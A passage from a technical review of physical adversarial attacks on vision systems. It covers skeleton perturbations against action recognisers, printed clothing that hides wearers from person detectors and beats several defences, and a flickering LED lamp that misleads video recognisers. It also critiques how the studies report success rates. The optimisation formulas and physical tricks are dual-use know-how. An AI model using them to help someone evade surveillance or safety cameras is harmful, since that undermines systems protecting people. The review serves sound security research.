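CIASA's shifts are harder to convert to physical distances. Liu and colleagues equate ε = 0.02 with a twentieth of the average skeleton's height, or 85 mm for someone 1.7 metres tall. On that scale, the limit of 0.25 they set for moving a foot in their leg example would be over a metre. If the limit is instead in metres, as NTU's coordinates normally are, it would be a more believable 25 cm.

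| Change | Size | Compared with an error of 41 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, any wrong label | about 6 mm per joint | 0.15 times |
| CIASA, ε = 0.012, if coordinates are in metres | 12 mm along each axis | 0.3 times |
| CIASA, ε = 0.012, by the stated scale | 51 mm along each axis | 1.2 times |

A change smaller than the error can still work, as faint pixel noise does, by adding up many tiny effects. Sixty frames of 75 numbers make 4,500 coordinates. Spread over three axes, 6 mm and 41 mm come to about 3.5 mm and 24 mm per coordinate. Suppose each millimetre moves the recogniser's score by the same small amount g. If every shift pushes the score in the harmful direction, their total effect is

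4,500 × 3.5 × g = 15,750g

The typical total for independent random errors is only

√4,500 × 24 × g ≈ 1,610g

so the attack outweighs errors that are seven times larger.

However, real estimation errors are not independent. An estimator that misjudges the depth of an arm tends to make the same mistake across the whole arm and again in the next frame. If the 4,500 errors behave like n independent ones, each shared by a block of coordinates, their typical effect grows to 4,500 × 24 × g / √n, which exceeds the attack's effect when n is below about 47. If each coordinate's error stayed constant throughout the clip, n would be 75, and the two effects would be similar in size.

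The calculation also assumes that the estimator passes on the whole 6 mm. Many pipelines smooth joint positions over time, which would remove a change that reverses from frame to frame. In the earlier example, averaging each pair of neighbouring frames cancels the hand's sideways shaking completely, but it would not remove a steady lean in one direction.

Zheng and colleagues tested a defence against their own attack that gives some indication of the combined effect of noise and smoothing. They added random noise to the altered skeletons, smoothed them over five or seven frames and averaged the recogniser's output over 50 noisy copies. The recogniser then gave the correct action for 40% to 62% of the sequences altered to get any wrong label, and for 42% to 79% of those altered to get a chosen one. A camera system has only one noisy estimate, not 50 to average, but the result suggests that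 many of these attacks only just succeed and that modest errors would make them fail.

Larger, slower movements avoid both the precision problem and the estimation error. Cao and colleagues found that replacing the lower body with a different posture tends to change a recogniser's label for an upper-body action such as drinking. Sitting, crouching or kneeling moves the legs by hundreds of millimetres, which a performer can do and a pose estimator should detect. The attacker loses most control over the new label. Anyone watching can see the change in posture, but a person drinking while kneeling does not look like an attack.

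## Printed clothing against person detectors, and what it means for pose estimation

An attacker could also try to make a camera system report the wrong joints by wearing something rather than moving differently. The closest filmed evidence is for clothing that hides its wearer from a person detector. A top-down pose estimator looks for joints only on people who have been detected, so it would return no skeleton for the wearer. Disrupted detection also caused roughly half of the OKS Attack's damage to top-down estimators.

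### Modelling a shirt that folds

In 2019, Thys and colleagues showed that people could hide from a detector by holding up a pattern printed on cardboard. Unlike cardboard, a shirt folds and stretches as its wearer walks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured this folding and built it into the optimisation.

They filmed people in a shirt printed with a checkerboard, and software located up to 128 of its corners in each frame. The movement of the corners between two frames showed how the cloth had deformed. To work out where the cloth between the corners had gone, they used a thin-plate spline, a smooth function named after the way a thin metal sheet bends. It gives the horizontal displacement of a point p = (x, y) as

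Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σᵢ cᵢ · U(‖pᵢ − p‖), with U(r) = r² log r

where pᵢ is the position of corner i. A second function of the same form gives the vertical displacement. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern evenly, as if it were still flat. The sum adds local bending, and cᵢ sets how much of it comes from corner i.

The optimisation used EOT with folding cloth added to the simulated conditions. Software drew the candidate pattern onto the shirt with these deformations, along with simulated changes in scale, brightness and blur. It then adjusted the pattern to lower the detector's highest confidence in any box around the wearer, averaged over the footage.

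The main target was YOLOv2, an early fast detector. For the digital projection, software drew the pattern onto checkerboard shirts in ten videos not used in the optimisation. For the physical test, Xu and colleagues printed the shirts and filmed two or three people walking, one of them in an attack shirt, in 24 phone videos with 928 frames in total. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and still found the person in ordinary clothes, which excluded frames where the detector missed everybody.

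| Pattern on the shirt | Digital projection | Physical test |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patch, designed for cardboard | 24% | 18% |
| Xu and colleagues' method without the spline | 48% | 37% |
| Xu and colleagues' method with the spline | 74% | 57% |

Modelling the folds therefore accounts for 20 of the 57 percentage points of success in the physical test. The same method was less successful against Faster R-CNN, at 61% in the digital projection and 47% in the physical test.

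Xu and colleagues found that the pattern that worked best in software was not the best one to print. They varied the weight of total variation, the term that favours smooth patterns. At the lowest weight they tried, success against YOLOv2 rose to 82% in the digital projection but fell to 51% on the printed shirt, probably because the camera could not resolve the sharper detail.

Success also depended heavily on the wearer's surroundings, angle and distance from the camera. The shirt worked in 64% of frames indoors, 47% outdoors, and 59% in new places with new people. It worked well up to 20 degrees from straight ahead and up to 4 metres away. At 30 degrees the body began to hide part of the print and success dropped sharply, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. A thin-plate spline can't help when the wearer turns, because it only moves points within the image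 and has no information about cloth on the far side of the body.

The shirt's effectiveness depended on posture even at 1 to 2 metres with the camera straight ahead. It hid the wearer in 63% of frames when they ran in place, 53% when they crouched and 32% when they sat. Exercise coaching and fall alarms deal with these changes of posture, so the average for people walking overstates how well the shirt would work in those applications.

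### Covering the whole body

A patch printed on the chest works only while the camera can see the chest. Covering the shirt with copies of the patch does not reliably solve this, because from most angles the camera sees only pieces of several copies. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, instead optimised a repeating texture so that any piece of it would work.

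The program treats the pattern's repeating unit as if its right edge joined its left edge and its top joined its bottom. If the unit is 100 columns wide, a 50-column piece starting at column 80 contains columns 80 to 99 followed by columns 0 to 29. By optimising many randomly placed pieces, the program makes the joins between units as effective as the middle, so a tailor can cut a dress or skirt from the cloth without lining up the pattern. To test the clothes from all sides, three people wore them and turned slowly in front of a camera 2 metres away and 1.38 metres above the ground, once indoors and once outdoors.

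Hu and colleagues' method handles changes in view but does not model how the body bends. *UV-Attack* builds such a model from a short video of the wearer, using a neural network that can redraw the person in new poses. For every visible point, the network outputs the body part and two coordinates on its surface, like a position on a flat sewing pattern. The colour at each position stays the same as the body moves, so the program can change the clothing without rebuilding the model of the person. It redraws an image in under half a second.

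The optimisation then averages over poses as well as views, lighting and backgrounds. To produce poses that the wearer never struck in the video, it draws random numbers from a distribution fitted to the wearer's own poses and to those in MPII, and converts each number u to a joint angle:

θ = a · tanh(u) + b

Here a is half the width of the angle's permitted range and b is the range's midpoint. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every value of u gives a permitted angle. For an elbow that bends from 0 to 150 degrees, a and b are both 75, so u = 0 gives 75 degrees and u = 1 gives about 132.

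On rendered people in unfamiliar poses, the clothes hid the wearer from Fast R-CNN in 93% of images. Much of this success came from how much of the body the pattern covered. A pattern on the upper body alone worked in 23% of images, compared with 84% when it also covered the arms and thighs. Success fell by 20% to 35% when the same pattern was put on a different rendered person, so the clothes are also partly specific to one wearer.

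*UV-Attack* reports a headline physical success rate of 85%, compared with 25% for an earlier set of camouflage clothes. Its main physical results are 82% against the detector used to design the clothes, 78% against Mask R-CNN and 65% against Deformable DETR, a transformer detector. In a test in six settings at distances of 1 to 5 metres, success ranged from 92% to 98%. In three one-minute videos, filmed in a hallway, on a lawn and in a library, it was 84%, 83% and 80%.

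These attacks all optimise single images, so a pattern can do well on average and still fail briefly every time the wearer takes a step. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, optimised a shirt, trousers and a hat over whole walking sequences. A simulator moved the shirt and trousers according to physical properties such as stiffness and weight, and each frame t received the weight

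wₜ = exp(γLₜ) / Σₖ exp(γLₖ)

where Lₜ is the detector's confidence in that frame and γ is 2. A frame with a confidence of 0.9 counts about five times as much as one with 0.1, because exp(2 × 0.8) ≈ 5. The optimisation therefore concentrates on the moments when the wearer is easiest to see.

The most recent of these attacks, *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026), assembles camouflage from small tiles. It chooses each tile's appearance and position so that the clothes look like ordinary camouflage and each small area still contributes to the attack. Its main results, a 97.5% success rate against YOLOv5 and an average of 86.2% across several detectors, come from digital tests. So do its distance results, in which success falls from 96% at 3 metres to 61% at 9 metres. The physical evidence consists of example images and a graph in which success exceeds 90% at most angles, but the main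 text does not include the number of people or frames the graph represents.

| Clothing | Detector, confidence threshold | Digital | Physical | How the physical test worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | YOLOv2, 0.7 | 74% | 57% | 24 videos of people walking, shared among several shirts |
| *UV-Attack* | Fast R-CNN, 0.5 | 93% | 80% to 98%, depending on the test | Six videos at 1 to 5 m, and three one-minute videos |
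| Zhou and colleagues | YOLOv3, 0.3 | 94.7% | 86.2% | 48 clips from all sides, starting 3 m from a camera 2.5 to 3 m up |
| Wang and colleagues | YOLOv5, not stated | 97.5% | above 90% at most angles | People and frames not counted in the main text |

The rows in the table suggest steady progress, but they are hard to compare because the papers use different thresholds for the confidence a box needs before the system counts it as a person. If the detector gives the wearer a confidence of 0.4, the attack counts as a success for Xu and colleagues and *UV-Attack*, but as a failure for Zhou and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues' 86.2% is therefore more impressive than the same figure would be at Xu and colleagues' threshold, although the detectors and cameras also differ.

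Comparisons within a single paper are not much more reliable. *UV-Attack* and Zhou and colleagues both tested Hu and colleagues' texture against YOLOv3 on rendered people, and both required a correct box to overlap the person by at least 10%. The texture succeeded 8.4% of the time in *UV-Attack*'s test and 80.7% of the time in Zhou and colleagues', although *UV-Attack* used a higher confidence threshold, which should have helped the attack. *UV-Attack* used varied poses and cameras up to 30 degrees above the horizontal, while Zhou and colleagues used a walking figure and a different range of camera positions. Both groups also had to fit Hu and colleagues' pattern to their own digital body. A new attack may owe much of its lead over older ones to being tested in conditions similar to those it was optimised for.

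Detectors also miss people in ordinary clothes. In the digital tests for *AdvTiles*, unoptimised random camouflage had a success rate of 12.8% overall, but 32% at 9 metres and 49% when the figure stood side-on. The optimised camouflage reached 96% side-on, so about half of that success would probably have happened without optimisation. Zhou and colleagues report no figures for ordinary clothes, which makes it hard to tell how much of their 86.2% comes from the pattern.

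### Counting frames and counting clips

All of these success rates are percentages of frames. A 30-second clip at 10 frames per second contains 300 frames, but they aren't independent trials, because the wearer, garment and lighting stay the same and neighbouring frames are almost identical. If the detector misses the wearer in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next.

Statisticians often estimate how much information such a clip holds with

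n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of frames, ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same clip, and n_eff is the equivalent number of independent trials. If ρ is 0, the clip is worth 300 trials. With an invented but unremarkable value of 0.2, it is worth 300 / 60.8, or about five. If every frame gives the same result, it is worth one.

The margin of error on Xu and colleagues' 57% is about 3 percentage points either way if the 928 frames are treated as independent, and about 20 points if each of the 24 videos is treated as a single trial. The actual margin lies between these figures. It may be nearer 20 points, because they compared shirts made by three methods for each of two detectors and do not say how many of the 24 videos show each shirt.

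In its physical tests, *UV-Attack* averages 94% over 600 frames in six settings and 82% over roughly 5,400 frames in three longer videos. If frames were independent, the margins of error would be about 2 points and 1 point, and a 12-point gap would be almost impossible by chance. The place, the wearer's movements or something else about each video evidently affected the result, but there were only nine videos from which to identify the cause.

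Zhou and colleagues deserve credit for also reporting results for whole clips. They filmed 48 clips of about 180 frames each for their full outfit and another 48 for each of three reduced versions.

| Outfit | Frames hidden, digital | Frames hidden, physical | Whole clips hidden, physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.7% | 86.2% | 39.6% (19 of 48) |
| Without the hat | 70.9% | 61.7% | 12.5% (6 of 48) |
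| Without the sequence weighting | 86.1% | 71.3% | 4.2% (2 of 48) |
| Without the cloth simulation | 58.3% | 56.6% | 2.1% (1 of 48) |

The outfit hid the wearer in every frame of 19 of the 48 clips, so all the failures were in the other 29. In those, the detector found the wearer in about 23% of frames on average, since (19 × 100 + 29 × 77.2) / 48 ≈ 86.2. If every frame were an independent trial with an 86.2% chance of success, the chance of hiding the wearer in all 180 frames of a clip would be only 0.862¹⁸⁰, or about one in 400 billion.

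The two measures can also differ greatly on how much a design choice matters. Leaving out the sequence weighting lowered physical success by a seemingly moderate 15 points when counted by frames, but reduced it to almost nothing when counted by clips.

Which measure matters depends on the system. An alarm that reacts to anyone entering a room may need only one frame, so an attack that hides the wearer in 86% of all frames would still fail in 29 of the 48 clips. An action recogniser needs a usable sequence of joints, and losing most of the frames may be enough to stop it. If it sampled 30 frames evenly from one of those 29 clips, the wearer would be detected in about seven of them on average, and those might all come from the same second of the movement.

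The 48 clips are limited evidence about the method because they all show the same design. An outfit from a new run of the optimisation, printed elsewhere and worn by someone of a different build, might do better or worse. Zhou and colleagues do not say how many people wore the outfit they tested.

### Clothes against defended detectors

Most defences against printed attacks look for a patch, a small region that stands out from the picture. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, suspected that such defences would fail if the pattern covered most of the body. They first enlarged an ordinary patch in image files. FNC, a defence that caps unusually strong signals inside the detector, gave good protection at the usual patch size, but it no longer helped when they made the patch 1.5 times as wide and designed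 it to defeat FNC.

They then printed shirts and trousers and tested nine defences on Faster R-CNN. Two actors, both between 178 and 188 cm tall, turned in a circle 4 metres from the camera. An attack succeeded if the detector drew no box around the wearer with a confidence above 0.5 and an overlap above 0.5. One set of clothes targeted only the undefended detector. Another was designed to fool the undefended detector, a version with FNC and a version with adversarial training (training on attacked images) all at once.

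| Defence | What it does | Success of clothes designed for the undefended detector | Success of clothes designed for three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | trains the detector on attacked images | 5% | 65% |
| IDBD | filters areas with unusually dense detail | 25% | 70% |
| UDF | adds a trained frame to the image | 73% | 81% |
| LGS | dampens areas with sharp changes between pixels | 28% | 83% |
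| Jedi | finds areas of dense detail and paints over them | 79% | 88% |
| APE | clips unusual signals in suspicious areas | 92% | 95% |
| SAC | outlines patches and removes them | 96% | 96% |
| NAPGuard | locates patches with a trained detector | 96% | 96% |
| FNC | caps unusually strong signals | 95% | 98% |

These results all come from physical tests. The clothes designed for three versions did well against every defence, including seven not used to design them. For these clothes and two other sets, success rates against SAC and NAPGuard were exactly the same as with no defence, so both apparently failed to detect the clothing as a patch.

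Adversarial training did much better than the paper's title suggests. The defended detector held clothes designed for the undefended one to 5%, even though its developers had trained it on faint noise over the whole image and not on clothing. Zhang and colleagues could get past it only by optimising against the trained model, which requires knowing its parameters. This defence may still be a serious obstacle for an attacker who has only guessed which detector the camera uses.

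"Breaks" is also too strong a word for a 65% success rate, because the detector still found the wearer in about a third of the frames. Most defences worked best when the wearer stood side-on, where less of the pattern was visible. From straight ahead, the clothes succeeded more than 80% of the time against all nine defences.

The rates in the table all correspond to whole numbers of frames out of 128, so the comparison probably rests on 64 frames from each actor. The difference between adversarial training and IDBD in the last column is then only six frames, and their order could easily change with another pair of actors. The rise from 5% to 65% is far too large to dismiss as a result of the small sample.

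In Zhang and colleagues' digital tests on rendered people, Jedi was the strongest defence against the clothes designed for three versions, but it ranked only fifth when the actors wore them. Zhang and colleagues think unrealistic rendering helped Jedi. Defences can also harm normal detection. SAC reduced the detector's average precision from 89% to 48% on rendered people wearing harmless random patterns, so a pose system that used it would lose skeletons even without an attack.

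### From a missing person to a misplaced joint

The studies by Xu, Zhou, Zhang, Wang and their colleagues, and *UV-Attack*, all evaluate their clothing by a detector's bounding boxes, and none reports errors in joint positions. Any conclusion about pose estimation is therefore an inference, strongest for a top-down system that uses one of the tested detectors. Even there, a successful attack does not always mean a missing skeleton.

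One reason is how these tests count boxes. With an overlap threshold of 0.5, a box around only the upper 45% of the wearer counts as a success for the attacker. A top-down estimator given this box will crop the image to it and look for joints inside. It may well locate the head, shoulders and elbows correctly but misplace the knees and ankles, which are outside the crop. In Zhou and colleagues' digital tests, raising the overlap threshold from 0.01 to 0.5 increased attack success from 87% to 96%, so up to 9 percentage points of the higher figure may come from boxes that still touched the wearer. These partial boxes are the most likely way for existing clothes to cause misplaced joints, but the attacker can't control where the joints go.

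The confidence threshold matters for the same reason. A pose system that accepts boxes with a confidence of 0.3 would produce skeletons for some of the people that Xu and colleagues counted as hidden at 0.7. A system that carries boxes over from earlier frames could also cover a short gap in detection, but it would miss a person whom the clothes hide for the whole clip.

Moving a predicted joint within a correct bounding box is a different task from hiding a person from the detector. The optimisation behind the clothing only lowers the detector's confidence that a person is present, and includes nothing that would raise a false peak in a joint heatmap. The printed pattern may therefore contain nothing that resembles a wrist, and the pose network might work normally if it received the right crop.

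Evidence on transfer gives little reason to expect a pattern made for a detector to mislead the joint-finding network as well. In Xu and colleagues' digital tests, a pattern designed for either YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN hid the wearer from the other in only 10% to 13% of frames. Zhou and colleagues' later clothes, designed for YOLOv3, hid the wearer from YOLOv8 in 84% of frames and from Deformable DETR in 63% when printed, but these models are all detectors. A joint-finding network is trained to locate body parts in a crop presumed to contain a person, so it has nothing comparable to a detector's confidence score for the pattern to suppress.

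The clothes could still disrupt joint detection, since they cover the shoulders, elbows, hips and knees with strong shapes. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the hat lowered the attack's physical success rate by 24 points, and suggest that the head is an important cue for detecting people. The hat may also affect where a pose estimator places the head's keypoints. However, busy patterns and loose sleeves might make joints harder to find even without optimisation, so a test would need to separate their effects from those of the optimised pattern.

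Much of the footage for such a test already exists. Zhang and colleagues drew the correct boxes by hand, so researchers could run a joint-finding network on those boxes and score its output by OKS against hand-marked joints. They would also need footage of the same people in clothes of the same cut with an ordinary bold pattern. If the joints were equally accurate in both outfits, the attack would affect only detection. If not, researchers could next optimise a garment directly for joint error.

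Single-stage models such as YOLO-Pose need to be tested separately. If the model's confidence in a candidate person falls below the threshold, it discards the box and the skeleton together, so clothes that hide people from ordinary YOLO detectors might also remove skeletons from YOLO-Pose. But training on joints gives the network different parameters, and results on related detectors vary too much to show whether the clothes would still work. For example, *UV-Attack*'s pattern for Fast R-CNN hid rendered people from YOLOv8 only half the time.

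The inference from person detectors to pose estimation is weakest for bottom-up models such as OpenPose, which don't use person boxes and so have no confidence score for a whole person that the clothes could lower. A shirt and trousers leave the face, hands and feet uncovered, so the model may still find the nose, wrists and ankles even if the pattern hides the hips and shoulders. It would then have to group these keypoints with several links missing, and might return part of a skeleton, split one person into two or attach a wrist to somebody nearby.

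## A flickering lamp against video action recognition

An action recogniser that reads whole video frames needs neither a person box nor joints, so clothing that hides someone from a person detector may not affect it. But it processes everything the camera films, including the light in the room. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) attacked one with a colour-changing bulb in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021.

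The main target was I3D, a convolutional network that assigns each 90-frame clip one of the 400 actions in Kinetics-400. The researchers had white-box access to the network and computed the flicker on video files before trying it in a room.

### One colour for each frame

The attack adds one amount of red, one of green and one of blue to every pixel in a frame, then chooses three new amounts for the next frame. A 90-frame clip needs 3 × 90 = 270 numbers, whereas an attack that could change each pixel separately would need 90 × 224 × 224 × 3, or about 13.5 million.

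The change is the same everywhere in the frame, so it doesn't need to be lined up with a body or a wall. Unlike a printed pattern, a uniform tint doesn't look different when it moves, tilts or shrinks. It also survives resizing, because averaging neighbouring pixels with the same offset leaves the offset unchanged.

In exchange, the attacker gives up a lot of control and can choose only the colours and their timing. The lamp adds the same offset to every pixel in a frame, whereas ordinary pixel noise can vary from pixel to pixel. Brightening therefore helps the attack at some pixels and hurts it at others, and these effects partly cancel. Timing presumably matters because I3D's filters span several frames and respond to changes between them.

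Most pose estimators discussed so far process each frame separately, so each input would be only a slightly tinted image and the order of the tints would not matter. An action recogniser that takes joint positions as input is therefore probably much harder to fool this way, although Pony and colleagues did not test one.

### Penalties for strength and for abrupt change

The search looks for the sequence of offsets δ that minimises

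λ · (β₁D₁ + β₂D₂) + (1/N) · Σₙ ℓ(F(Xₙ + δ), tₙ)

Here F(Xₙ + δ) is the recogniser's output for clip n with the flicker added, tₙ is the correct label and N is the number of clips. The loss ℓ is high when the recogniser is right. D₁ and D₂ are penalties that make the flicker harder to see, and λ, β₁ and β₂ set their weights.

The loss depends on

q = (probability of the correct label) − (highest probability of a wrong label) + m

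It equals q when q is at least m, q²/m when q is between 0 and m, and 0 when q is negative. Once a wrong label leads by the margin m, the search therefore stops trying to increase that lead and only makes the flicker fainter. In one example with m = 0.05, the label changed after 40 steps. By step 600, the flicker had faded and the wrong label's lead had settled at 0.05. The fainter flicker helps to hide the attack, but a lead of five percentage points leaves little room for error if a lamp reproduces the colours imperfectly.

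The first penalty measures strength:

D₁ = (1/3T) · Σ δₜ²

where T is the number of frames and the sum covers all frames and all three colours. The second measures abrupt change:

D₂ = (1/3T) · Σ [(δₜ₊₁ − δₜ)² + (δₜ₊₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₋₁)²]

The first part of D₂ penalises any change between frames, and the second penalises changes of direction. If one colour brightens steadily by 10 levels per frame, each frame adds 10² = 100 to the first part and nothing to the second. If the colour instead alternates between +5 and −5, each jump is still 10 levels and adds 100 to the first part, but it also adds (−5 − 10 − 5)² = 400 to the second. The total penalty for the flicker is five times as large, although the colour stays within 5 levels of the original.

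Pony and colleagues compared the two penalties on a clip of someone juggling, chosen because it was hard to attack. When they penalised only the flicker's strength, the average offset was 2.97% of the full brightness range and the average change between frames was 4.84%. When they penalised only abrupt change, the offset rose to 7.45% and the change between frames fell to 2.20%. They considered the stronger but smoother flicker less noticeable. This is plausible, but they report no test with viewers.

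### Results on video files

Pony and colleagues excluded clips that I3D already misclassified, so the success rates below count only new errors. Any wrong label counted as a success. The grey levels are their percentages converted to the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Flicker computed for | Attack success rate | Average offset | Average change between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip | 100% | 3 levels | 2 levels |
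| All clips of one action | 90.2% | 33 levels | 27 levels |
| Any clip (universal) | 93.0% | 40 levels | 40 levels |
| Any clip, starting at any moment | 83.1% | 46 levels | 36 levels |

An attacker who knows the exact clip can use a very faint flicker. Knowing only the action helps much less, since the flicker for a single action is nearly as strong as the universal one. The universal result has strong statistical support for digital video, because Pony and colleagues tested the flicker on 5,000 clips they had not used to compute it.

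The last row is the most relevant to a lamp, because an attacker in a room does not know which frame the recogniser will treat as the first. During optimisation, Pony and colleagues rotated the pattern by a random number of frames for each clip, wrapping colours from one end to the other. This is much like EOT, but it varies start times instead of camera views. The lamp can then repeat the pattern in a loop, and any 90 consecutive frames will contain the whole pattern in the same circular order, whichever colour comes first. The success rate fell by about ten points even though the average offset grew.

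All the universal patterns are strong, so Pony and colleagues tested whether any flicker would do the same, using three kinds of random flicker. One drew offsets evenly between the optimised pattern's lowest and highest values, another used only those two extremes, and a third shuffled the optimised values across frames and colours. The table gives success rates with offsets capped at 20% of the brightness range, or 51 levels. R(2+1)D, R3D and MC3 are 18-layer networks that read 16 frames at a time.

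| Recogniser | Flicker optimised for it | Flicker optimised for another recogniser | Most successful random flicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 93.0% | not tested | 48.0% |
| R(2+1)D | 79.0% | 56% to 59% | 42.0% |
| R3D | 90.3% | 70% to 75% | 57.6% |
| MC3 | 77.1% | 59% to 61% | 47.1% |

Random flicker alone made I3D misclassify almost half of the clips. The shuffled pattern is the most informative control because it has exactly the same strength as the optimised one. It succeeded 42.0% of the time on I3D, so choosing the order and colours well raised the success rate by 51 points, to 93%. That is strong evidence that the optimisation works, but the 93% figure on its own overstates its effect.

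Transfer also looks less impressive when compared with the controls. A pattern made for R(2+1)D fooled R3D 74.6% of the time, compared with 57.6% for shuffled flicker. Across the three smaller networks, transferred patterns beat the best random flicker by only 12 to 17 points. These networks have similar designs, and Pony and colleagues could not exchange patterns between them and I3D because the input formats differ.

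The universal flicker quickly becomes less effective as it gets fainter. When it was limited to 10%, its success rate on I3D was 58.4%, compared with 23.6% for the best random flicker. At 5%, the rates were 26.2% and 12.2%.

### From numbers to a lamp

For the physical test, a computer sent the colours over Wi-Fi to an LED bulb while a camera recording at 25 frames per second filmed someone performing actions. Pony and colleagues had to deal with several differences between changing the light and adding numbers to a video file.

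A bulb takes time to brighten and dim, so it cannot follow sudden jumps. The penalty on abrupt change also helps with this problem, and the researchers made the patterns smoother for use in the room. A bulb also cannot emit negative light, but about half of the changes the attack needs may be darkening, so they set the bulb's normal brightness to around half of its maximum to let it dim as well as brighten.

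Pony and colleagues also had to calibrate the colours. Increasing the bulb's green light can also raise the camera's other colour channels, because the lamp's and camera's colours overlap. Suppose 10 extra units of green light raise the camera's green by 10 levels and its red by 2. To change only the green, the program must reduce the red light enough to remove those 2 levels. Pony and colleagues measured these effects and corrected for them. The random rotations dealt with the unknown start time.

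The digital tests leave out other differences that may matter. Adding 20 levels to every pixel in a file brightens black trousers and a white wall equally, but a lamp brightens a surface in proportion to how much light that surface reflects. If the wall reflects 80% of the light and the trousers 5%, the same lamp at the same distance adds 16 times as much to the wall. The light also weakens with distance. The filmed change is therefore not uniform, although the attacker still has no pattern to align.

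A camera's automatic exposure would partly undo slow changes in the lamp's brightness by darkening the picture as the lamp brightens. Pony and colleagues do not say whether they turned it off. Their rotations also shift the pattern only by whole frames, which doesn't cover a lamp that runs slightly slower than the camera. With a lamp 1% slow, the pattern would slip by almost a frame over 90 frames. Smooth patterns should tolerate this better than abrupt ones.

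The lamp also competes with other light in the room. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025), a study of how lighting affects models that combine images and text, notes that bright surroundings can overwhelm an attacker's light. The universal pattern's limit of 51 levels gives a rough idea of how much light the lamp would need. To move a mid-grey surface from 128 by 51 levels in either direction, the brightness has to change by 51 / 128, or 40%. A lamp at half power can at most double its output or switch off, so it would have to provide at least 40% of the light on that surface. This assumes that pixel values rise in proportion to light, but cameras usually compress bright tones, so the lamp would need a larger share. It may easily provide that much in a dim room, but not beside a sunny window.

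### The filmed examples

In the first kind of physical attack, Pony and colleagues knew the scene and the action in advance. They filmed someone ironing under normal light, computed a flicker pattern for that recording and played it through the bulb in a similar scene, where the person stood in a different position and wore different clothes. While the lamp flickered, I3D's probability for "ironing" fell and its probability for "drawing" rose. The correct label returned after the attack. The researchers describe the flicker as small, which is consistent with the low strengths needed to attack a single clip digitally.

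The label did not change immediately, because I3D classifies the latest 90 frames, or 3.6 seconds of video. One second after the lamp starts, only 25 of those frames contain flicker. It takes 3.6 seconds for flickering frames to fill the buffer, and just as long for them to leave it after the attack stops. To hide a short action, an attacker would therefore have to start the lamp before the action begins.

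The second kind used a universal pattern for unknown scenes and actions. In an illustration of the attack, I3D labels juggling as skydiving. Pony and colleagues acknowledge that people can see the flicker. They suggest using it against systems that nobody is watching, or relying on observers to mistake it for an ordinary fault. Its visibility limits the attack in an occupied room, where someone may turn off the lamp.

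The paper presents both kinds of attack through example videos, which show that a flickering lamp can change I3D's label in a real room. Neither the main text nor the supplement gives a physical success rate or the number of attempts behind the examples. The videos also lack a control with random flicker, which matters because random flicker caused so many errors in the digital tests. Playing the same colours in shuffled order through the same bulb would have provided this control.

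As with the filmed clothing, measuring a meaningful success rate would also require many separate performances. The recogniser makes two predictions per second, so a minute of footage would give 120 predictions but only about 17 non-overlapping clips.

The 93% success rate is the digital result for I3D alone, but the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to the flickering lamp across several recognisers. The survey also calls the offsets practically unnoticeable, which may be true of those fitted to one clip but not of the universal pattern with the 93% rate. It describes the lamp as the only physical attack on action recognition, although there is also work on printed patches, which has its own claim to being the first such attack.

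### Later tests with light

Two later groups tested the flicker on other recognisers, but only in video files. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues used 1,900 clips that all four of their recognisers classified correctly in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021). Their version of I3D differs from Pony and colleagues' and reads 32 frames. They do not say whether they fitted the flicker to each clip or used a universal pattern, so their results do not directly test either the 100% or the 93%.

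| Recogniser | Accuracy under flicker | With image smoothing by added noise | With shuffled frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 29.3% | 34.8% | 82.8% |
| SlowFast | 36.1% | 40.9% | 80.4% |
| ir-CSN | 31.9% | 39.3% | 71.2% |
| X3D | 36.7% | 51.6% | 73.3% |

The flicker changed the label for 63% to 71% of the clips, which confirms that other groups can make the attack work, though less reliably. It was less effective than ordinary pixel noise, which reduced accuracy to 8.3% or less. Smoothing each image hardly helped against the flicker, as expected, because the flicker adds no fine detail to remove.

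Shuffling nearby frames worked much better. Hwang and colleagues average the recogniser's output over several shuffled versions of the clip. Ordinary recognition stays fairly accurate because these models depend heavily on objects and backgrounds. They classified 62% to 69% of clips correctly even when every frame was a copy of the same still image. The flicker depends more on frame order. Shuffling might protect less well against the strong universal pattern, though, since Pony and colleagues' shuffled version still fooled their I3D 42% of the time.

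*Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024) included MViT, a transformer, among the recognisers it attacked. It tested a detector only on attacked clips that the recognisers had misclassified, so it gives no attack success rate. Under flicker, the average probability assigned to the wrong label was 0.06 for CSN, 0.12 for SlowFast, 0.37 for X3D and 0.39 for MViT, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 under ordinary iterative noise. The low figures make sense for an attack that stops once a wrong label is slightly ahead. A system that ignores uncertain predictions might therefore report no action under flicker instead of a false one.

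Their detector compares the recogniser's prediction with that of a separate model that matches individual frames to the names of actions. If one gives a high probability to skydiving and the other to juggling, the detector treats the clip as suspicious. Given one flickering clip and one clean clip, it would rate the flickering one more suspicious 87% to 91% of the time. This is useful but would still cause many false alarms on a camera that runs all day.

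Attackers of face recognition have tried to make their light harder to see. *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (2023) describes two earlier attempts. One used infrared LEDs, which people cannot see but a camera filter can easily block. The other projected a disruptive pattern onto the face, rapidly alternating it with a second pattern meant to hide it. It is unclear whether alternation would work for the attack on action recognition, which needs the camera to record a particular colour in each frame.

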